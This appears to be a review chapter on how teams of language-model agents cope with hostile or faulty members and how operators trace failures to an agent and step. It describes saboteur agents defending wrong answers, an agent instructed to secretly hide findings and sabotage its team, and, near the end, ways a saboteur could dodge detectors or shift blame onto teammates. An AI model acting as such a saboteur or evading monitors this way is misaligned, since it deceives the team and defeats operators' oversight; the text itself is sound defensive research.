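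Changing the game protects better against selfish groups than against saboteurs. In an example from Geffner and Tennenholtz, three pirates share 300 coins equally, but any two can rob the third and take 150 each. If either robber can also kill his partner and keep all 300 coins, two selfish pirates can no longer rely on each other. Geffner and Tennenholtz proved that a designer who can add actions and set their payoffs can protect any Nash equilibrium in this way, if the payoffs in the original game are bounded. The protection assumes that conspirators would betray each other for profit, so two pirates who only wanted the third to get nothing could still rob him together.

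In larger groups, a saboteur may do less damage to each of the others. *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that some kinds of large game have some built-in resistance to irrational players and to coalitions, although there is no such guarantee for games in general. Suppose each member of a group can contribute 1 point to create 3 points, which everyone shares equally. If two saboteurs stop contributing, each of the others loses 0.6 points in a group of ten, but only 0.006 in a group of a thousand. However, selfishness is more tempting in the larger group, because a member gets back only 0.003 of each point contributed, compared with 0.3 in the group of ten. And in Halpern's bargaining game, a larger group is no safer, because one person leaving still ruins the deal for everyone, and there are more people who might leave.

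## Teams of language-model agents with a hostile member

Byzantine agreement and the schemes that replace a mediator rely on honest members to follow a protocol exactly. Language models receive their instructions as text and follow them only approximately. A team of them may therefore fail to agree even when every member is honest, and a hostile member makes agreement harder.

### How a team reaches an answer

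Many teams use some form of debate. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers over five rounds, reading the others' latest answers before each revision. *When Debate Helps* (2026) instructed each agent to check its answer against the others', write a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement, and then give a final answer. A judge model broke ties in the final vote.

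Copies of a booking service can vote because honest copies give identical answers to the same requests. Language models often answer the same request differently, so an agent that contradicts its teammates may still be honest. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested four models on hundreds of game scenarios, running each scenario five times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action all five times in 92.7 per cent of scenarios, but Qwen3-235B did so in only 60.3 per cent.

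The reasons agents give are also hard to check. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that found a bug in a program but accepted the same faulty code when a comment said the bug had been corrected.

Models share mistakes, as separately written programs do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but those that failed picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

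*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on this loss. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For nine models judging 1,000 items, ρ was 0.391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges joined it, the total would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), on all ten benchmarks, groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, and on that benchmark the diverse groups also gave fewer correct answers, because they left more questions without a majority. Voting cannot help when every model gets a question wrong. *When Does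 Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports such questions in open-ended maths and coding, even with 67 models to choose from, but hardly any in multiple-choice tests.

### Treating mistakes as honest faults

Patel and colleagues assume that models make mistakes independently and not deliberately. When no agent is trying to deceive the group, 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to reach the right answer by majority vote even if *f* of them are mistaken, whereas 3*f* + 1 are needed if some may be deceptive. Their system gives each small task to five agents, groups answers that mean the same thing, and chooses the answer with the most votes. If that answer has less than 60 per cent of the votes, the system adds more agents, up to 13.

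With independent errors and an error rate of 5 per cent per agent, the majority of five is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues report that the full system makes only 3.4 errors per million tasks. But they also put the correlation between errors of models from different families at about 0.08, and give this upper bound for a group with correlated errors:

(1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*,

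where *p* is one agent's error rate and *P* is the group's error rate if errors are independent. With ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.4 per cent, or 4,000 errors per million. For 13 agents, the bound promises 3.4 per million only if ρ is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues state that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This can't be right, because at that correlation the bound is almost the error rate of a single agent.

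A hostile member does more damage to a majority vote than an extra honest mistake would, because it can be wrong every time. Suppose that in a group of five, each honest agent errs independently 5 per cent of the time, and that all wrong answers agree. One saboteur wins the vote if at least two of the other four agents err, which happens in 1.4 per cent of cases. Two saboteurs win if at least one of the other three errs, which happens in 14 per cent.

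### Agreeing on a number

In a majority vote, a program outside the team counts the answers. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents could agree on a decision by themselves. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent a number and a justification to all the others, and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

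A game could end in one of three ways:

- **Valid agreement.** All honest agents held the same number, and at least one honest agent had started with it.
- **Invalid agreement.** The agents voted to stop while the honest ones held different numbers, or a number that no honest agent had started with.
- **No agreement.** The 50 rounds ran out.

Without hostile members, a conventional program could win every game by having all agents switch to the lowest number from the first round. The language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6 per cent of 600 such games. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen.

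When the instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present, although none were, valid agreement among Qwen3-14B agents fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Distrust harms an honest team, much as a noise filter's false corrections do harm in a game without noise.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even a single hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid number. In computer science terms, the groups mainly lost liveness (eventually reaching a decision) rather than safety (never reaching a wrong one).

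The rules made it easier for a hostile agent to delay a decision than to cause a wrong one. It could cause a delay by voting to continue, which its instructions described as usually the best choice, but to cause a wrong decision it had to influence what honest agents proposed or persuade them to stop too early. In a group with three hostile agents, stopping required eight of the eleven votes, so if those three voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one hostile strategy, and a different stopping rule might have produced more wrong decisions and fewer timeouts.

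The difference between no decision and a wrong one matters to whoever relies on the team. People can see when a team has not decided, and can step in or fall back on a default, as the generals do when they retreat, but they may not notice a wrong decision. However, a timeout is enough for a saboteur who only wants the cooperation to fail.

No protocol could have guaranteed valid agreement with a hostile member present, because the group had to settle on a number that an honest agent started with. Suppose all the opening numbers differ and the hostile agent behaves exactly like an honest one that started with 31. The others can't tell that it is hostile, so whichever number the group's rule selects might be the hostile agent's. This requirement is stricter than the two conditions that Lamport and colleagues set for the generals, who can agree on any order if the commander is a traitor.

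Both models in the experiment were small, and others may coordinate better. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over who would take which goal. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round in more than 90 per cent of conflicts. With two Llama models, they did so in 70.7 and 60.6 per cent. Most of these conflicts involved only two agents, so the task was probably easier than getting sixteen agents to choose one number.

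### Discarding extreme proposals

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put a wrapper from classical control theory around the agents in a similar game. Before an honest agent sees the latest numbers, the wrapper removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest, where *f* is the number of hostile agents it allows for. If *f* is 2 and the numbers are 2, 19, 21, 23, 24, 26 and 49, the agent sees only 21, 23 and 24.

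The team had fifteen honest agents, all running on a small Llama model. Under the 3*f* + 1 bound, a suitable algorithm could cope with up to seven hostile agents alongside them. Without the wrapper, the honest agents often failed to agree when there were only two hostile agents. In three batches of ten games, for example, they succeeded one, three and four times. With the wrapper, they succeeded every time. The wrapper also helped when no agent was hostile, raising agreement from six games in ten to all ten, presumably because the agents then had a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

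It also worked when *f* was higher than the actual number of hostile agents. With *f* set to 6, the honest agents always agreed, whether there were zero, two or four hostile agents. An operator therefore doesn't need to know the exact number of saboteurs, but still has to guess a safe upper limit.

The game suited the wrapper in other ways. It had no vote on stopping, so a saboteur could not keep it from ending, and agreement on any number counted as success. The hostile agents followed instructions to push towards the extremes, where the wrapper removes values, and did not know about the wrapper. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could propose numbers inside the honest range. The method also needs answers that can be ordered from lowest to highest, and plans and explanations have no such order.

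### Scoring other agents' answers

An agent can instead rank written answers by how likely it thinks they are to be correct. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, built a method on this idea and called it Self-Anchored Consensus. Suppose Ana, now a language-model agent, wants protection against up to *F* unreliable neighbours, meaning agents that send messages directly to Ana. The method works as follows:

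1. Ana answers the question and scores this answer from 0 to 1.
2. Ana and the neighbours exchange answers.
3. Ana scores each neighbour's answer, ignoring any confidence that the neighbour claims.
4. Among the answers that score lower than Ana's own, Ana discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
5. Ana reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises the original answer or keeps it.

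Every honest agent does the same, and in the experiments the team repeated steps 2 to 5 six times. Each agent calls its model once for the first answer and twice more in each round, so a team of seven makes 7 × 13 = 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

The method also requires a communication network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. In a fully connected team of seven, the smaller group has at most three members, so each of them has at least four neighbours outside it, and the team meets the condition for *F* = 3. Two clusters joined by a single link would fail it even for *F* = 1, because the agents at either end of the link could discard each other's answers, leaving each cluster to reach its own conclusion.

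Lee and colleagues prove that if the network meets the condition and no reliable agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, every agent has at least one answer left after discarding, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Under the same conditions, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others after the discarding.

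In the Byzantine generals problem, seven generals can tolerate at most two traitors, yet *F* can be 3 here. The results don't conflict, because Lee and colleagues do not guarantee that honest agents will agree. Their method protects the quality of what each agent reads, as judged by that agent. If Ana can check a proof, one correct proof is more useful to her than three wrong ones, so the honest agents don't need to outvote the hostile ones.

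Lee and colleagues compared their method with the earlier CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to answers whose senders claim high confidence. In most tests, the team had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one hostile one, which sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. In the last test in the table, the team had four strong agents and three hostile ones. The ranges cover the networks they tried. The last two columns show how often a majority of the honest agents reached the correct answer.

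| Test | Strong model | Accuracy of strong agents before discussion | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83–84% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| 500 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025, a maths competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

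The new method clearly beat CP-WBFT, but the test used an attack on CP-WBFT's weakest point, which is that a hostile agent can choose its own weight and so does not need good arguments. Lee and colleagues describe two other rival methods but do not test them.

In the HMMT test, a simple vote before any discussion would have been right every time, because the four strong agents, a majority of the seven, had each solved every problem. Six rounds of discussion lowered the result to 93 per cent and used 84 more calls. Discussion helped more on the 500 maths problems, where the weaker agents' accuracy rose from between 42 and 44 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent. Patel and colleagues' approach therefore needs fewer calls and is at least as good if most agents are already right, while scoring and revising can help if many are wrong but able to recognise a better answer.

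The method depends on that ability. Suppose Ana has a wrong answer and scores it 0.95, but gives the correct answers of three neighbours 0.3 each. With *F* = 3, Ana may discard all three correct answers. Lee and colleagues name this overconfidence as a main way the method can fail. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and score a persuasive false answer above its own, and step 4 never removes such an answer. The proofs still hold in both cases, but they don't show that the highly scored answers are true.

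Scoring the messages also doesn't stop an attacker who has tampered with Ana's memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues more generally that a defence at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another.

### A member that argues for a wrong answer

The hostile agents in Lee and colleagues' tests claimed certainty but did not tailor their arguments to the other agents. Nilayam and colleagues gave a hostile debater a wrong answer, made by altering the correct one, and told it to defend this answer with brief, plausible reasoning. It had the same length limits as the other debaters.

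The experiment began with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B working on hard maths problems. One copy was then replaced with gpt-oss-120b, which was either honest or hostile. The table covers only the honest agents.

| Team | Answers changed in the first revision | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Two Llama agents and an honest outsider | 42% | 35% | 71% |
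| Two Llama agents and a hostile outsider | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The Llama agents changed their answers about as readily for a hostile outsider as for an honest one. Part of the improvement with an honest outsider may come from the outsider's own answers, which count towards the average.

An operator who can't tell whether an outsider is honest has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Nilayam and colleagues use the share of changes that end badly to calculate a break-even probability, the chance of hostility above which the outsider is not worth having. An honest outsider lowers that share by 53.9 percentage points and a hostile one raises it by 0.9, so the break-even probability is about 98 per cent. It is much lower when calculated from final accuracy. An honest outsider adds 29 points and a hostile one removes 20, which gives 29/(29 + 20), or about 59 per cent.

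Mixing models can also protect a team that already has a hostile member. Nilayam and colleagues counted how often at least one honest agent had abandoned the correct answer by the end, on problems that all the honest agents had solved at first. This happened on 14 per cent of these problems with three honest Llama agents, and on 31 per cent when one of the three was hostile. When an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest Llama agents in the team with a hostile member, the rate fell to 6 per cent. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the rate was about 9 per cent with or without a hostile member, and the same replacement lowered it to 5 per cent.

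### Team structure and checking roles

Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of team: linear, where work passes from one agent to the next; flat, where all agents talk to one another; and hierarchical, where a leading agent directs or judges several others. They tested two existing systems of each kind on coding, maths, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. One tool rewrote an agent's instructions so that it did its job but added mistakes that were hard to spot. The other inserted mistakes directly into an agent's messages, which let the researchers control the number of mistakes. On a scale of 100, linear teams lost an average of 23.7 points, flat teams 10.5 and hierarchical teams 5.5. The researchers attribute the smaller loss in hierarchical teams to a leading agent that sees several versions of the answer. However,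 they tested only two systems of each kind, so differences in the systems' roles and instructions may explain part of the ranking.

Faults sometimes improved a team's work. In one case, an agent noticed an inserted bug and asked for a fix. The programmer agent's new version also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. Faults in agents that assign tasks did more damage than faults in agents that carry them out.

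Huang and colleagues also tried two additions. The Challenger is an instruction to every agent to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before they arrive, so it acts as a wrapper around the whole team. The table shows the coding score of a linear team of three.

| | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
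| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted in messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together the checks recovered 96 per cent of what was lost to the faulty instructions. They work even when no one knows where the mistakes come from, whereas replacing a bad member requires finding the agent at fault. But a role that lets an agent rewrite every message would also be ideal for a saboteur.

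Later work makes the ranking of team structures look much less general. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams more than 29,000 times while losing, delaying or damaging messages between honest agents. Flat teams completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, linear teams 3.3 per cent and hierarchical teams 3.2 per cent. The hierarchical structure had been the most resilient in Huang and colleagues' tests.

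The flat teams gained almost all of this advantage when a fault struck the message carrying results to the agent that checked or decided. In a flat team, that agent could often get the information by another route. When a fault struck an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. The two rankings are compatible if the number of independent routes to the correct information matters more than the shape of the team. Huang and colleagues' leading agents had such routes because several agents had worked on the same task.

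Switching to a flat structure helped more than switching to a better model. On matched cases, the change of structure rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failures, while the change of model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a separate experiment, in which teams that could return to earlier steps neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made a linear team collapse. Stronger models were not always more robust in that experiment either. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that resilience to random failures rose with the number of agents and links, and presents a system that designs a team's structure and instructions automatically.

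Zhou and colleagues found that about a fifth of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76 per cent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still read like a normal message. A malicious third party with access to the network might therefore do better to shorten messages than to block them.

### Deciding from small sets of messages

Before language-model agents became common, researchers studied the same problem in agents that learn by trial and error. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for an agent that receives several messages, fewer than half of them hostile. The agent is trained to act on *k* randomly chosen messages at a time. In use, it works out an action for every possible set of *k* messages, then takes the most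 common action, or the median if actions are numbers such as speeds.

Suppose Ana receives eight messages, two of them hostile, and *k* is 2. There are 28 possible pairs, of which 15 contain no hostile message. Most of the suggested speeds therefore come from clean pairs, and the median must lie within the range that those pairs suggest. With *k* = 3, only 20 of the 56 sets are clean and the guarantee fails. In general, for *m* messages of which *C* are hostile, *k* must satisfy

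C(*m* − *C*, *k*) > ½ C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a choice among separate actions, the most common one must get more votes than there are sets with a hostile message, which in this example is 13. At least one clean set must then have supported it.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence in a game with nine agents searching for food and a simulation of ten distributors managing stock. With one or two hostile messages, their agents did about as well as with none, even against an attacker that had learned which messages would do most harm. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than undefended agents. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Training against learned attackers, a common alternative, gave no better protection than training without a defence.

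A small *k* makes the agent safer but gives it less information. The defence suits messages that overlap enough for any two to point to roughly the same action. If only one teammate has seen the food, most pairs leave out that teammate's message, and the vote will tend to ignore it. The agent also needs training on small sets of messages first, so the defence is not quite a wrapper.

Two later methods relax parts of this design. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) drops the assumption that an attacker can reach only a limited number of messages. *Robust Communicative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) lets agents give less weight to messages that look harmful, instead of treating all messages alike. An agent can then make fuller use of the messages it trusts, but it has to judge which ones to trust.

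## Tracing a team's failure to one agent and one step

Failure attribution means finding which agent, and which step, caused a team to fail. An operator who wants to correct or replace the agent at fault usually has to look for it in a log of dozens of messages. A defence that filters suspect answers during a task does not show which agent caused the task to fail. One tool could in principle attribute failures for any team of language models, since every such team leaves a written record.

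### Three ways to read a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and work with files. Of these, 126 came from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. Three experts read the logs, named the agent and the step at fault in each, and discussed the cases they were unsure about until they agreed.

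They were looking for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ<sub>*i,t*</sub> for the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected. The decisive error is the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>*i,t*</sub>) = 0.

The experts judged this by reading, without rerunning the teams.

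Shaokun Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first one it labelled decisive, or pick which half of the log contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over both sets of logs, when it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

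| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare everybody's contributions, but the worst for finding the step. On the logs from generated teams, it found the step less often than a random pick would have. No method found the right step in more than 8.8 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated that always naming the last step would have been right in 12 per cent of them.

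Later tools are much more accurate. Naagarajan and Streif put the best published step accuracy at 52 per cent for the generated teams and 28 per cent for Magentic-One. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a method called FALAT as identifying the right agent in 73 per cent of the Magentic-One logs and 68 per cent of the others. Some of the progress comes from additions to existing methods. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a filter that picks out the unusual parts of a log before a language model reads it, and reports gains of 11.2 per cent in agent accuracy and 7.7 per cent in step accuracy across six methods. Even so, an operator who replaced whichever agent FALAT identified would remove the wrong one after more than a quarter of failures.

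### Failures with several causes or none

Some of the remaining mistakes may come from assuming that each failure has one decisive error. Suppose Ana looks up a price, Ben counts the items and Carla multiplies the two numbers. If Ana and Ben are both wrong, correcting either mistake alone still leaves Carla with a wrong total, so neither mistake is decisive. Suppose instead that only Ana is wrong, and that Carla was supposed to check the price but didn't. Correcting either agent's mistake would have saved the task. Under the definition, Ana's mistake is the decisive one because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, would count Carla's as decisive, because the team could still have recovered until she skipped the check. A tool that follows one rule will score lower on a benchmark that follows the other.

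*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, including runs from Who&When, and found that a second, independent fault contributed to the failure in 26 of them. An error typically passed through five recorded steps before anyone could see its effect. In nine in ten of the Magentic-One runs, the team had evidence against the mistake but never used it, so several agents had a chance to stop it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity about who is at fault by collecting several experts' views on each failure, without requiring them to agree on one culprit.

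Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the paper's April 2025 version, 42 per cent of failures were specification problems, such as badly defined roles or agents that ignored their roles. Another 37 per cent arose between agents, and 21 per cent came from poor checking of the result.

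The 37 per cent is the share of failures that arise between agents, not the share with no single culprit. Ben can cause such a failure alone, by ignoring a teammate's advice or withholding information the others need. Other failures between agents have no single culprit, for example when Ana's request is ambiguous and Ben does not ask what she means. Some failures outside the 37 per cent have no culprit within the team, because the person who wrote the instructions made the mistake. Replacing an agent would not help in those cases, since the new agent would receive the same instructions.

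Other failures have no decisive step because the agent gives up. Naagarajan and Streif studied single agents that handled airline and retail customers, and checked every failed run by computer for an action that had put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. By convention, the point where the agent gave up is then labelled as the decisive step, and it is usually near the end. On several sets of such runs, always naming the last step was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time, and no tool that Naagarajan and Streif tried on them did better.

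The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step also ranged from 0 to 87 per cent, depending on the agent and the task, so a tool's score on one team is a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Replaying a run with one step corrected

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, and some researchers now carry it out. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, recorded small models doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating compensation for late deliveries. They gave each failed run to a second model, the diagnoser, which had to name one step and one replacement action. They scored the diagnosis as follows:

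1. Restore the shop to its exact state before the chosen step.
2. Carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue by itself. Do this five times.
3. Do the same with the agent's own original action, as a placebo.
4. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

In one run, the final check found a missing or incomplete e-mail to a customer. Nine of the 13 diagnosers rewrote the e-mail. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo, so they each scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, whereas three in five did with the original refund, so it scored −60 points.

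The placebo is needed because agents that fail once often succeed on a second attempt. *MASIF* (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to teams. In one of its seven set-ups, restarting failed runs from the suspect step without changing anything rescued 42 per cent of them, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. Corrections did help in four set-ups, but without the placebo, the diagnoser would have been credited with chance recoveries in the other three.

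Grok 4.7 had the highest average score over 62 failures, 51.3 points, but the 13 models' scores were too close to rank them. There were five failures that none of the models repaired. Naming the last step no longer helped. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

These results come from single agents making honest mistakes. Canale and Soulis also kept only mistakes that an agent made repeatedly and seldom recovered from, so the scores may not apply to one-off mistakes. Failures with two causes are even harder to trace, because the test allows only one correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replays a run with different steps changed and uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide responsibility among steps that interact. This value averages the effect of correcting a step over every possible order of corrections.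 In the example of the wrong price and the wrong count, the task succeeds only after the second correction, whichever that is, so Ana and Ben each get half the blame.

Replay also requires restoring the run exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 real coding runs replayed exactly. Most of the others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. Researchers can reset a simulated shop to an earlier state, but they cannot undo e-mails that a team of agents has sent to real customers.

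### Planted errors that give themselves away

Labelling failures takes experts a long time, so newer benchmarks plant errors in successful runs. *Who&When Pro* (2026), the successor to Who&When, replays a successful run up to a chosen step and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail, so the agent and step at fault are known. This produced 12,326 failed runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) also uses replay and planted errors, to train a small model to find faults. On Who&When, this model outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 per cent.

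But planted errors can differ from natural ones in ways unrelated to the fault. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It was not given the task or the other steps, so it could not check whether a step contradicted them. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*, and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another system. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found it in 59 per cent of the text-game runs.

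In the text game, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to rely on this and scored at least 99.7 per cent. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, these models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. Any tracer that learns from planted errors, including AgenTracer's, runs a similar risk.

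The risk matters most to an operator choosing a tool. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3 per cent of 163 errors. The classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors, and GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent. On errors the agents had made themselves, which are the kind an operator's own team produces, the classifier found only 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 found 55 per cent.

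A measure that gives partial credit can also make a bad tool look better than it is. On Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents may share the blame, a method that blamed every agent scored 49.2 on such a measure, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. The first method named exactly the right agents in only 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4.1.

### How far to trust a flag

All these tests start from a run that has failed, so there is something to find. An operator who monitors a working team has to search among messages that are mostly harmless. Suppose that 2 per cent of messages are harmful, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them while also flagging 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The share of flagged messages that are harmful is

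180 / (180 + 490) = 0.27.

Nearly three flags in four are false, even though the detector is right about 95 per cent of all messages.

A team that automatically excluded every flagged agent would soon remove most of its honest members. If false flags are independent, an honest agent has a 92 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in its first 50 messages. Excluding agents only after several flags works better. Suppose that one of ten members is hostile and that a fifth of its messages are harmful, which again makes 2 per cent of the team's messages. After 50 messages each, the saboteur has 11 flags on average and an honest member has 2.5. A rule that excludes anyone with seven or more flags catches the saboteur 94 per cent of the time, but it also removes at least one of the nine honest members about 10 per cent of the time.

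Even this calculation is optimistic. A detector that mistakes an honest agent's writing style for a sign of sabotage may flag it repeatedly, so more messages strengthen the false case against it. A saboteur that knows the rule can escape 82 per cent of the time over 50 messages by making only one in twenty harmful, and those two or three harmful messages may be all it needs.

Real detectors have the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that compares an agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. When they allowed it to wrongly flag 10 per cent of successful runs, 25 per cent of its flags were correct if one run in twenty failed, but only 6 per cent were correct if one in a hundred failed. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs a person should look at first.

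A false alarm does less harm if the response is mild. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing how a run would end. A supervisor saw each irreversible action in advance and could replace one action per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs that were going to fail and in 2 of 25 that were going to succeed. If only 2 per cent of runs were going to fail, about four in five interventions would be unnecessary at those rates. But the unnecessary interventions did almost no harm, because the agent usually went on to finish the task. The same rates would be unacceptable if each intervention removed an agent from the team.

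Supervising agents is a different skill from diagnosing their failures, at least for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it explained the failures afterwards and 30.6 when it tried to prevent them. It tended to intervene early and make the agent reread something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no reliable difference between their two scores.

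### Finding the fault without finding the motive

Most of these methods locate a fault without determining whether it was intentional. If Ben reports a wrong number, the decisive error is the same whether Ben misread it or lied. *Aegis* (2025) describes a benchmark of the same name that mixes accidental and deliberate errors. It produces one type of failure by instructing an agent to secretly hide important findings and sabotage the team. A tool can therefore score well on the benchmark without distinguishing a faulty member from a hostile one.

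Some methods do separate the agent that started a problem from those that passed it on. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tells its judge not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, and *BLADE* (2026) looks at what information each agent received and how it used it. *PropGuard* (2026) comes closer to examining motives by checking whether a suspect agent is manipulating others, has adopted a false position from a compromised neighbour, or has trusted corrupted tool output. Agents that are honestly unsure should escape blame. But *PropGuard* treats a claim without evidence as one sign of manipulation. Honest language models also make such claims, and a careful saboteur can supply some evidence.

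No study seems to have directly tested failure tracing against an agent that tries to shift the blame. The nearest is *POIROT* (2026), in which the team's own agents assess themselves and vote on who failed, so the faulty agent can defend itself. Its benchmark plants errors in otherwise normal sessions, and these are easier to deal with than an agent that tries to frame a teammate.

Xu and Gao's experiment suggests that framing another agent might take little effort. The reasoning they added after the error contained no accusation, yet it led the trained models to attribute the error to later steps. Only one agent acted in those runs. In a team, another agent could take the later steps, so a saboteur might escape blame just by keeping the conversation normal after its attack.

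Ben will find it harder to shift the blame under replay, because correcting an innocent agent's step will not normally rescue the run, whatever Ben has written about that step. But replay relies on the agents continuing in good faith. If the operator corrects only Ben's first harmful action, Ben can do the damage at a later step, and the correction will appear to have made no difference. The operator would have to replace Ben for the rest of the run.

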